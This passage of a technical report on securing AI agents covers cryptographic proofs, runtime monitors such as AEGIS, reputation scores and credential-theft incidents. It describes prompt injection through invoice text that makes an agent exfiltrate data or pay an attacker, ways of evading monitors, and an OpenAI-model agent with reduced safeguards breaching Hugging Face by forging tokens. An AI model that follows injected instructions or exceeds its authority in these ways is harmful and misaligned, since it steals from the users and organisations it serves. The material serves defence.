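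#### Proving that a request satisfies a policy

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, prove a narrower statement about each request. The service sees the agent's public identifier, a hash of its plan, a nonce and a time. The proof is meant to show three things:

- The agent knows the secret behind its identifier.
- The plan matches the hash.
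- The plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy the policy.

For the invoice agent, the private attributes might be Maria's approval limit and department. The payment service would learn that a payment satisfies the customer's policy, but not her limit.

The proof of concept took 352 milliseconds to produce a proof and 309 to verify it, and each proof was 805 bytes. Both times include starting a new program, so a service that keeps running would probably be faster. The policy was small, and the complete proof used 531 equations. Larger policies would take longer to prove but about the same time to verify.

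None of the published conditions ties the private attributes to an issuer's signature, so a dishonest agent could apparently invent a higher limit. A real deployment would have to check a signed credential inside the proof. The proof system also requires a setup ceremony that everyone trusts, and new equations for each new policy.

As with any checkpoint, the harness could also get one request approved and send another. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández leave this problem open. If the agent commits to each payment separately, the payment service can check the request it receives against the hash in the proof. For actions on the vendor's own server, no outside party can make that comparison.

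### Why proofs of large models are still costly

Proving which model produced an answer takes far more work than proving a spending limit. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives three reasons.

A proof needs one exact answer, but graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers, and the provider has to serve that version to customers. With Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Benchmark scores were less affected, with two Qwen3 models losing at most 1.7 percentage points on a knowledge test and a maths test.

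Fast proof systems also do arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime, in this case one slightly above two billion. A model's sums can exceed that prime and start again from zero, which could let a false calculation pass, so Sable has to prove that the values stay within limits. A 16,384-token text also produces about 600 billion values that the prover must commit to, too many to hold in memory at once.

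Progress has still been fast. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* provide earlier measurements, on different hardware:

| System | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 s on 32 processor threads |
| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | Llama-2-7B | 388 s |
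| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one graphics processor |
| FlashProve, as reported by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor |

Generating a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, which is small compared with a €1,840 payment. But if the invoice agent makes 30 model calls of that length, proving them all takes 46 minutes on one processor. Each proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to verify.

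Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 18.8 megabytes each. By default, one proof checks only the next token after a 1,024-token text, and it doesn't check random sampling. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is meant for commercial model services, reads only the weights that a request uses. It stores about 32 bytes per parameter, or almost 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

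### Running the computation again

An auditor can also check an answer by running the model again on the same input. Zhou's replay tests showed that this works poorly with many commercial models. It works much better if the auditor has the weights and fixes the software, hardware type and random choices. Solberg describes a more tolerant method called TOPLOC, in which the provider supplies hashes of features from the model's intermediate values, and an auditor with the model checks them approximately.

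If the auditor doesn't want to do all this alone, a committee can repeat the run and the auditor can accept the majority's answer. It takes less computation to accept the first answer unless someone challenges it, but then at least one honest party must be watching.

Re-execution cannot include the tool calls, because repeating the payment call would pay the supplier again and repeating the database query might return newer invoices. The auditor therefore has to use the recorded tool results, and if those are false, the replay will accurately reproduce a false record of what happened.

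### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | What it proves | Cost | Whom or what the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained log with an outside copy | Nobody has changed the record since the copy left the server | Negligible | Whoever wrote the entries and whoever keeps the copy |
| AEX signature | An issuer linked this answer to this request | About 1 ms to check | The issuer and any accepted intermediaries |
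| Web proof | A named server returned this answer | First call 15–80% slower; 32nd call about 2 to 8 times as slow | The notary and the provider |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a small program | The program gave this result for some secret input | 0.35 to 40 s to prove, under 0.4 s to verify | The proof system, its setup if it needs one, and the source of the inputs |
| Cryptographic proof of a large model | The committed model produced this answer | 41 to 50 times the normal running time with Sable | The proof system and the source of the inputs |
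| Re-execution | The same recorded input gives the same answer | At least one more run | The recorded inputs, and the committee if there is one |

The payment service can check an authorization proof, an AEX signature or a web proof before it executes a payment. If the bill isn't urgent, it could also wait a minute or two for a proof of the model. A log of earlier work can help it decide whether to admit the agent, but the log entry for a payment can only confirm it afterwards. Re-execution is also mostly useful afterwards, because the service would otherwise need the model and all its inputs for every request.

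Requiring evidence in advance also deals with some missing records. If the payment service refuses every payment that arrives without a web proof, the vendor gains nothing by leaving the proof out. The hijacker's payment can still go through, because the model did request €18,400 after reading her invoice, and the web proof for that request is genuine. Together with the recorded tool results, the proof would help an investigator trace the payment to the invoice.

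## Checking behaviour while the agent runs

Suppose the hijacker wants data this time instead of money. She adds a line to the small print of an invoice, telling any agent that reads it to fetch the customer's supplier list and send it to her server. When the invoice agent asks the database for the list, every check passes:

- The certificate is valid, because the request comes from the registered process on the vendor's machine.
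- The token is valid, because Maria did delegate this work and hasn't withdrawn her approval.
- The request signature verifies, because the harness made it.
- The configuration and hardware reports match, because an invoice changes neither the agent's settings nor its code.

The agent then sends the list to the hijacker's server, which checks nothing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this a confused deputy because the attacker starts the action, but the agent carries it out with the user's authority. OWASP (2025), a group that ranks common security risks, cites a real-world example, EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data.

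If a hijacked agent contacts a server that it doesn't need for its task of paying invoices, only its behaviour reveals the hijacking. Behavioural attestation records this behaviour in signed reports, which a verifier compares with the limits declared for the task.

### How AEGIS works

The system that Li and colleagues built for shared supercomputers is called AEGIS. On these machines, a scheduler called Slurm starts and stops each user's jobs, and an agent inherits all of its user's permissions. If the user works on three projects, an agent assigned to one of them can read the files of all three. AEGIS holds the agent to its own task as follows:

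1. Someone sets the limits by writing them out, choosing a template or having a language model derive them from the task description. AEGIS signs them and ties them to the job's number in Slurm, so that an attacker can't substitute looser ones.
2. A monitor on each machine watches six system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. These cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to other machines, sending data and starting programs. The monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the operating system's kernel.
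3. Every second by default, the monitor signs a bundle containing the agent's file accesses, its data totals and a hash of its process state, and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the limits. It also looks across agents, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another reads it shortly afterwards. Random challenges from the verifier prevent delayed reports.
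5. The verifier records its verdict in a hash-chained log, and Slurm carries out the response.

The limits cover five areas. The last column gives possible limits for the invoice agent.

| Area | What AEGIS can limit | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Allowed, forbidden and read-only paths; amount read | This week's invoices, but not payroll |
| Network | Approved addresses; amount sent | Database, payment service and model provider; 5 MB per run |
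| Tools | Allowed and forbidden tools | Invoice lookup and payment |
| Execution | Running time, memory and machines | Ten minutes on one server |
| Data flow | Project boundaries and sharing between agents | Nothing passes to another customer's agent |

The response depends on the verdict:

| Verdict | Response |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Minor violation | Slow the agent down by limiting its processor time and memory |
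| Moderate violation | Remove its access to shared storage |
| Severe violation | Suspend the job |
| Critical violation | End the job and revoke its credentials |

Slowing the processor would barely delay a fraudulent payment, so the invoice agent needs other intermediate steps. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests lowering monetary limits, requiring human approval, refreshing the agent's context or ending only the affected task. It also treats unexpected behaviour as possible evidence to assess under a policy, since such behaviour isn't always a failure.

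### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested the complete AEGIS system against four attacks on one 256-core server. The attacker hid instructions in a shared data file, left them in a temporary folder that another user's agent would read, compromised a tool, or had two hijacked agents pass data between them. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials.

With one second between bundles, the median time to detection was about 500 milliseconds, because the attacks started midway between two bundles. An attack that starts just after a bundle would take almost a full second to detect. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, detection took 50 milliseconds and the verifier used 0.44% of the processor, compared with 0.039% at one second.

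For the other comparisons, the researchers replayed scripted versions of the attacks:

| Defence | Attacks detected, out of four |
|---|---|
| Full AEGIS | 4 |
| AEGIS without known attack patterns | 3 |
| AEGIS with only file-path limits | 0 |
| Network data-loss prevention | 2 |
| File auditing | 2 |
| Strict sandbox | 2 |
| Analysis of each agent separately | 0 |

The known patterns belong to an optional layer that searches tool outputs and messages for text such as hidden instructions. Li and colleagues report that AEGIS detects 75% of attacks without this layer and 100% with it, a difference of one attack. Removing the volume limits, the sensitive-file check or the comparison across agents also made AEGIS miss one attack each time, the one that matched the missing part. The test therefore confirms that each part catches the attack it was meant for, but it doesn't measure how often detecting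 real attacks would require the pattern layer. An attacker may be able to evade that layer by rewording her instructions.

The monitoring overhead is low enough for most uses. In the worst cases, programs that only opened files took 24.0% longer, and programs that only read files took 28.3% longer. In simulations of mixed work, the overhead was 1.1% for ten agents and 4.0% for 500. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, measured an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5% for another eBPF monitor.

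AEGIS also raised no alerts in six legitimate workflows with 42 actions in total. One workflow came close to its data limit, and another involved two agents that were allowed to share files.

### How much six clean runs can prove

The kind of bound used for Zhou's replay tests also applies to false alarms. If a monitor raises none in n legitimate runs, the 95% upper bound p on its false alarm rate is given by

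p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Counting the 42 actions as independent gives an upper bound of about 7% on the false alarm rate per action. But actions in one workflow aren't independent, and counting the six workflows instead gives a bound of 39% per run. So the results are compatible with a monitor that interrupts more than a third of legitimate jobs. Showing a false alarm rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. The runs would have to differ, because replaying the same trace always gives the same result.

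The detection result has a similar problem. Even if the four attacks were a random sample of real ones, detecting all four would still leave an upper bound of 53% on the share of real attacks that AEGIS misses.

A different monitor did much worse on recordings from existing collections of attacks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that five general rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks in one collection and 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in another. They also flagged 29.3% of legitimate runs. The alarm came before the harmful call in only 52.4% of successful attacks. Some rules depended on where a value came from, and an attacker could defeat them in 94% to 99% of cases by planting one line of text.

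AEGIS should raise fewer false alarms than general rules, because someone writes its limits for each task. But I expect it to do worse on other people's recordings than on its own.

### Data lost before the agent stops

AEGIS lets an action happen and reports it afterwards. If an agent sends data at rate r, the monitor reports at intervals of T, and detection and containment take a further delay d, the loss in the worst case is about

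loss ≈ r × (T + d)

Suppose the hijacked agent sends invoices at 100 megabits per second, or 12.5 megabytes per second. With a one-second reporting interval and a half-second delay, the loss is 12.5 × 1.5, or about 19 megabytes. At 50 kilobytes each, that is 375 invoices. Reporting every 100 milliseconds would still let 7.5 megabytes out, because the half-second delay would remain. Keeping the one-second interval but using a firewall to cap the agent at 1 megabit per second would reduce the loss to about 190 kilobytes, or four invoices.

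In the live trials, the median loss was between 50 and 519 bytes. The scripted attacks sent almost the same amounts when they ran to completion, so the data had probably already left when AEGIS raised the alarm, and the losses were small because the attackers were trying to steal very little.

A payment request is also less than a kilobyte, so the monitor would report a fraudulent transfer only after the payment service had received it. The customer needs a checkpoint that can block the request before it reaches the service.

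### Misuse inside the limits

Li and colleagues say hijacked agents "inevitably produce" violations. That is too strong, and they acknowledge in their list of limitations that an action the limits don't cover isn't a violation. A forged invoice for a normal amount gets past these limits just as it gets past a checkpoint's fixed rules. A list of 2,000 suppliers might take up 200 kilobytes, well below the 5-megabyte limit, so the hijacker only has to find an approved address that will pass it on.

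Salfeld-Nebgen argues that behavioural monitoring is structurally ineffective against an agent like this, because each action matches the expected pattern. The argument is right about the forged invoice but less convincing for bulk theft, where a limit on the total can catch a series of individually normal actions.

Like the outbound firewall, a system-call monitor can't read the payee or the amount of a payment in encrypted traffic. *AgentSight* (Zheng and Yu, 2025) intercepts the agent's encrypted messages to and from its model and matches them with its system calls, adding less than 3% overhead. The messages give some indication of why the agent opened a file. However, AgentSight uses a second language model for part of the analysis, and the hijacker's text could influence that model too.

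### Trusting the monitor and the verifier

AEGIS assumes that the kernel, the monitor and the scheduler can be trusted. This is reasonable for a supercomputer centre that runs its own machines and wants to watch its users' agents. On the vendor's server, AEGIS would have the same weakness as a configuration report, because a dishonest vendor could change the kernel and hide files from the monitor. Hardware attestation of the kernel and monitor would make this harder, but AEGIS doesn't include it.

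The verifier is also an attractive target, because an intruder who took it over could approve everything a hijacked agent did, or shut down legitimate jobs and revoke their credentials.

### Limits written by a language model

Writing limits for every task is tedious, so people will want a language model to do it. Li and colleagues offer this option but don't measure how often the model gets the limits right.

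Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a similar job, in which a model read a description of an office task and chose which of 15 permissions the agent needed. On 100 test tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of cases and withheld a necessary one in 11%. A much smaller model trained for the job granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of cases and withheld a necessary one in 21%. No tested setting met the standard Noyan had set in advance, which was to withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 0.90.

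Compared with giving an agent every permission, limits based on the user's department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%, though that figure also counts permissions the model removed by mistake. The model reads the task description, so an attacker who can edit the description can obtain more permissions.

Translating written rules into code also introduces errors. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) gave a model 372 access rules in plain English. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results passed every test. Breaking each rule into parts, then generating and testing the code, raised this to 50.3%.

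The errors often made the rules too loose. The single prompt got 62.5% of prohibitions wrong, typically by producing valid code that prohibited nothing. It could also turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. Similarly, "pay invoices that Maria has approved" could become "pay invoices". The monitor would then enforce the wrong rule, so a person should read the limits before the agent starts.

### A million calls and ten attacks

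Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose it checks a million calls, of which ten are malicious. It catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

About one alarm in a hundred comes from an attack. Reviewing all 1,010 alarms at ten minutes each would take 168 hours. If the monitor ended a job at every alarm, it would interrupt about a thousand legitimate calls to stop ten attacks.

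This problem tends not to show up in published tests. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined eleven works and found that attacks made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of their mixed test sets. Even at 16.5%, about 99.5% of the alarms from the monitor in this example would be real. Six of the eleven works also included no test of their detector on a different benchmark, and the other five included only a partial one.

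For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only one legitimate call in 100,000. Proving that rate would take about 300,000 varied, legitimate calls without a false alarm. Adding a second check that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate calls would also make half of the alarms real, provided its mistakes are independent of the monitor's and it also catches all ten attacks.

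A milder response also makes false alarms more tolerable. The payment service could hold a flagged payment and ask Maria to confirm it, which is a nuisance but doesn't interrupt the rest of the agent's work.

### Testing whether an agent keeps to its card

A relying service might also want evidence of an agent's behaviour before letting it in. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source program that tests whether agents do what their cards declare. It reads the card and generates three kinds of request. For the invoice agent, they might be:

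- **In scope:** "Pay approved invoice 4471."
- **Out of scope:** "Book me a flight to Rome."
- **Near miss:** "Change supplier 12's bank details."

A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it keeps to the declared job. If AgentTrust can also see the agent's tool calls, it records which tools the agent uses for in-scope requests and asks a model whether each one fits the card. It then adjusts the scores:

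- If the agent uses a declared tool for an out-of-scope request, AgentTrust halves the score for that reply.
- If it uses an undeclared tool, its entire trust score becomes zero.
- If it answers an in-scope request without its usual tool, that reply scores zero. An invoice agent that reports a payment without calling the payment service, for example, has made it up.

An agent's tool calls can contradict its reply. An agent may refuse a request after using an undeclared tool, and a test that checks only the reply would give it a high score. Red Hat reports, without giving figures, that violations cluster around near misses, where a request shares vocabulary with the agent's real job.

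AgentTrust is useful for finding careless agents but weaker against the hijacker and the dishonest host. The test requests arrive as ordinary user messages, whereas the hijacker puts her instructions in an invoice. A dishonest vendor could recognise the tests and send them to a better-behaved agent. Red Hat acknowledges that the judge may share the agent's blind spots, that the tests cover only single exchanges, and that agents with dozens of tools are hard to test completely.

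### Carrying a behaviour score to another organisation

Some systems turn an agent's record into a running score. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes a scale from 0 to 1,000 with five tiers. People within one company can agree on what a score means. Other proposals try to make scores portable, so that a payment service could rely on other organisations' observations of an agent.

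Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, proposes that independent "scanners" measure samples of an agent's text and sign the results. They look for drift, hallucination and something called "alignment friction". Each relying service then calculates its own trust score T, between 0 and 1. The score falls when no new measurements arrive:

T(t) = T₀ × e^(−λt)

With a decay rate λ of 0.1 per hour, a score of 0.9 drops below 0.7 after two and a half hours, and the agent is no longer "trusted". A bad measurement of size M also multiplies the score by 1 − βM. If β is 0.5 and M is 0.8, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.54, which makes the agent "suspect". Below 0.4, it is "quarantined" and has to qualify again. (The values of λ, β and M here are only examples.)

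The draft sensibly lets old evidence fade, but the evidence itself is weak. The draft doesn't specify how a scanner turns text into numbers. The agent submits the text for scanning, so a dishonest operator could submit only harmless samples. Pelto admits that an agent could qualify with one model and then work with another, or earn a high score in a quiet setting and use it in a busier one. The scores also measure how far an agent departs from its usual behaviour, not whether it is malicious. The proposal was an individual IETF draft, set to expire on 6 October 2026.

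Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines public blockchain registries for agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks of agents' work. It already has many registered agents. The specification acknowledges that one party can pose as many reviewers (a Sybil attack) and that it cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities are non-malicious.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied these registries on three blockchains up to May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 items of feedback, most of it of little value:

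| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

According to *AgentValve* (2026), the analysis flags reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source, so it may flag some honest ones. With prices below six cents, the payment service has little reason to rely on the scores. A signature shows which account posted a review, but not whether that account hired the agent. Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, though an operator could still pay its own agent.

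### A good record and the next payment

Suppose the invoice agent has made 1,500 payments in a year without a known fraud. By the same formula as before, the 95% upper bound on the fraud rate is 0.2% per payment. That bound holds only if the next payment is made under the same conditions as the earlier ones, and the hijacker can change those conditions by writing a new invoice. A dishonest vendor could also behave well for a thousand small payments to get a large one accepted.

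The record may no longer belong to the same agent. The vendor could have replaced the model, and an ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's reputation with it. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that an unauthorised party can submit a copy with the original agent's memories and behaviour. In the paper's synthetic tests, a check that compared only the text of the old and new states accepted 60.0% of the invalid successors.

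AgentValve warns that a buyer who bases payment decisions directly on a reputation score may risk an arbitrarily large amount. It is safer to use the agent's record to adjust how often the service checks it, and to limit the possible loss separately. After a clean year, the payment service might ask Maria to confirm one payment in twenty instead of one in five, but it should keep the €2,000 limit.

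## When a hosted agent's credentials are stolen

If someone else is using the invoice agent's credentials, a year of clean payments is no evidence that the next one will be legitimate. An attacker can act in the agent's name by copying its bearer token, copying its private key, taking control of the running agent, or stealing the issuer's signing key. The payment service receives different evidence in each case, so a check that stops one attack can fail to stop another.

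### What the payment service sees

A thief who copies a bearer token can use it from his own machine. The token passes the payment service's checks on audience, scope and expiry time. The only signs of theft are in the context of the request, such as an unfamiliar network address or payments unlike the agent's usual ones. If the service also requires proof of possession, the thief's first request fails because he can't sign it. A plain API key works like a bearer token, except that it usually has no expiry date.

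A thief who copies the agent's private key can sign requests as the agent. He may also need the token bound to the key, but he can probably find it in the same place or use the key to request a new one. His signatures will then verify, though his requests will still come from an unfamiliar address. If the service requires a hardware report tied to the connection, he will fail unless he can get the genuine harness to answer the service's nonce for him. If the key is certified by SPIRE for an hour at a time, he can use it only until the certificate expires. If the vendor lists the matching public key in a web directory instead, the stolen key works until the vendor removes the listing and cached copies expire.

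An attacker who controls the live agent doesn't need to copy its credentials, because the harness will sign requests for her. If she controls only the text that the model reads, her requests still have to pass the harness's fixed rules, but if she takes over the harness itself, she can switch those rules off and request signatures directly. Either way, the payment service receives requests from the usual address with a valid token and a fresh signature. A hardware report would probably match too, since it covers the code that the server loaded at startup. Only controls outside the harness, such as the payment service's own limits, can still stop an attacker who has taken over the harness.

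A thief who has the authorization server's signing key can create his own tokens. He can name Maria as the subject and the invoice agent as the actor, choose any scope, and tie the token to a key he has just generated. Proof of possession then succeeds because he holds that key. A payment service can't detect the forgery by verifying the signature alone. The authorization server has no record of the token, so the service could detect the forgery by checking each token with that server, provided the server looks it up in a list of tokens it has issued.

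### Which checks still work

The table assumes that the attacker works from his own machine, except where he controls the agent or its harness.

| Mechanism | Copied bearer token | Copied private key | Control of the agent or harness | Stolen issuer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Ends the abuse, unless the thief can also renew the token | Ends it when the certificate expires | No effect, as the harness renews its credentials | No effect, as the thief issues new tokens |
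| Audience and scope | Limit where and how he can use the token | Limit him to what the issuer will grant the agent | Limit her to what the issuer will grant the agent | No effect, as the thief chooses both |
| Proof of possession | Stops him | No effect | No effect | No effect, as he puts his own key in the token |
| Address limit at the service | Stops him | Stops him | No effect | Stops him, if the service keeps the list itself |
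| Fixed rules in the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Stop a hijacked model, but not an intruder in the harness | Bypassed |
| Fresh hardware report | Stops him | Stops him, unless the genuine harness answers for him | No effect while the measured code stays the same | Stops him, unless he can also obtain a valid report |
| Monitor on the agent's server, such as AEGIS | No effect | No effect | Detects actions outside the declared limits | No effect |
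| Vendor's log compared with the service's ledger | Reveals extra payments afterwards | Reveals extra payments afterwards | Reveals only payments missing from the log | Reveals extra payments afterwards |
| Payees and limits enforced by the service | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit the loss |
| Fresh approval by Maria | Stops payments she rejects | Stops payments she rejects | Stops payments she rejects | Stops payments she rejects, if the stolen key can't sign approvals |

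The row about rules in the harness matters most for the invoice agent. Suppose the customer has set the €2,000 limit and the list of approved payees only in the vendor's harness. These rules stop the hijacker from sending €18,400 to account 77, because her request goes through the harness. But a thief with a copied bearer token can call the payment service directly and send the money, because the scope `payments:create` sets no limit.

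If the customer also registers the list and the limit with the payment service, that payment fails after any of the four losses. The attacker then needs an approved supplier as an accomplice, or a way to change the list. The service should therefore require more than an agent's token to change payees. Otherwise, someone who stole the issuer key could create a token that lets him add account 77.

### METR's stolen API key

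In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A bug in the AI-written dashboard silently disabled the login, which exposed the agents to the internet for several days. The attacker found the site, asked an agent for its model-provider key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000.

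That is more than $28,000 a day, but METR's staff didn't notice. They were used to heavy model use and strange error messages, because testing unreleased models produces both. Their internal dashboard didn't show all staff the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding its rate limit. The model developer had also given METR free credits, so there was no bill and no natural limit on use. METR found the source only after realising that the increase in use didn't come from an evaluation.

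If the harness had attached the API key outside the model's reach, as Kasselman and colleagues require, the agent could not have disclosed it. But that might only have delayed the theft, because the attacker also installed their own login key on the server and could have searched the server for the API key or sent requests from there. Proof of possession and an address limit would also have helped less than the table's first column suggests, because this attacker had control of the machine as well as a copy of the key.

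A hard spending limit of $2,000 a day would have capped the loss over three weeks at $42,000, whichever machine the key was used from. METR reports that it had no way to set such a limit on this kind of key at the time. Separate keys for each experiment might also have helped, since heavy use of a key whose experiment had ended would have been easier to spot. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, started monitoring for unusual key use and made its credentials expire sooner.

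### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so Salesloft, the company behind Drift, held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what happened when an attacker stole those tokens.

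From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from one company after another, then searched it for passwords and more keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number that lost data may be lower.

The relying service detected little that was unusual. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026) explains that requests from an integration a company has already approved don't set off sign-in alarms. The evidence is in the integration's later activity, which most Salesforce logging was not designed to show.

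Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker first logged in on the evening of 12 August, and over the next few days found out how much data there was and how many requests the system allowed. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support tickets in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide it. The stolen credentials were revoked three days later, and Cloudflare heard about the theft three days after that.

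The attacker also targeted Okta, which sells login systems. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attacker tried a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. Okta adds that DPoP would also have prevented the reuse of stolen tokens, which is correct if the attacker copied only the tokens. If Drift had stored its DPoP keys next to the tokens in an ordinary database, the attacker would probably have taken both.

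Revoking the Drift tokens did not disable the other credentials in the stolen data. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen support tickets, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. Other companies may have been slower. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), Cory Michal of the security firm AppOmni said that stolen secrets of this kind stay valid until each customer replaces them. The food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and an extortion attempt in January 2026, five months after Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens, and reporting connected the attack to data from the original theft.

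### Forged tokens at Hugging Face and Microsoft

In July 2026, an intruder at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, obtained a private signing key and issued identity tokens that passed verification, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*. The intruder was an AI agent running on OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a security evaluation.

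Hugging Face's response was delayed because its monitoring connected the suspicious signals but did not rate the alert as urgent or call the staff on duty. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reports that it revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and that a severe alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation, but Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

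In an older case, from 2023, a Chinese espionage group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read email at 25 organisations. The forged tokens worked for a month before Microsoft began investigating. The first access was on 15 May and the investigation began on 16 June, after a customer report, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft issues new warning over Chinese cyber espionage*. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft finds Storm-0558 exploited crash dump to steal signing key* reports that Microsoft believes the attackers took the key from a crash report on its corporate network, but no longer had the logs to prove it.

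That key was meant to sign tokens only for consumer accounts, yet Microsoft's business email accepted them. Microsoft has since updated its software libraries to check automatically what each key may sign for. The payment service needs the same check. If it works with 50 vendors, it should record which customers each vendor's issuer may vouch for, so that a key stolen from one vendor won't work for the customers of the other 49.

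### How long a stolen credential works

For a bearer token, let L be the time left before it expires, D the time until somebody notices the theft, and R the time it then takes to revoke the token. The thief can use it for

E = min(L, D + R)

This assumes that the payment service receives notice of the revocation. If it checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the token works for its full lifetime, L.

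For an issuer's key, L drops out, because the thief can sign a new token whenever the old one expires. A different delay takes its place. Services keep a cached copy of the issuer's public key, and each one accepts forged tokens until it drops that copy. If C is the time this takes, then

E = D + R + C

C, the time before a service refreshes its copy of the keys, varies between services. According to trackr.live, some software refreshes its copy on a timer measured in hours, while other software does so only when it encounters an unknown key. Most organisations haven't recorded these times.

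Suppose it takes two days to notice a theft and an hour to react, and that services cache public keys for a day:

| Stolen credential | Time left before expiry | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| API key without an expiry date | Unlimited | 49 hours |
| Bearer token copied at 14:03 that expires at 14:15 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Agent's private key with an hourly certificate | Up to 1 hour | Up to 1 hour |
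| Issuer's key, 15-minute tokens | Does not matter | 73 hours |
| Issuer's key, 1-minute tokens | Does not matter | 73 hours |

A thief who makes one payment a minute could make 4,380 payments in 73 hours. If the payment service's only limit is €2,000 per payment, he could take €8.76 million. Adding a cap of €20,000 in any 24 hours reduces this to €80,000, because he can reach the cap four times.

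Cutting the cache time from a day to five minutes would reduce the exposure from 73 hours to about 49. The services would then have to fetch keys far more often, and an outage at the issuer would affect them sooner. Faster detection would reduce the exposure more. If the issuer noticed the theft within an hour instead of two days, the exposure would be 26 hours even with the one-day cache time.

Removing a stolen issuer key also disrupts honest agents. In a planned key change, the old key stays valid for a while so that existing tokens keep working. After a theft, the issuer has to remove the old key immediately, and every agent needs a new token at once. That gives the issuer a reason to hesitate, so it should rehearse the procedure beforehand.

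### The campaigns of autumn 2026

Several security teams measured how quickly attackers now use stolen credentials. Much of the activity involved ARTEX, an open-source security-testing program that appeared in July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen state-sponsored and criminal groups using ARTEX.

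Microsoft's report of 5 November describes an agent that searched public code on GitHub for leaked secrets, found one that worked and began taking data from a company's cloud key store, all within five minutes. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that this was a single observed case, not an average. When some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, it corrected them in about 28 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*.

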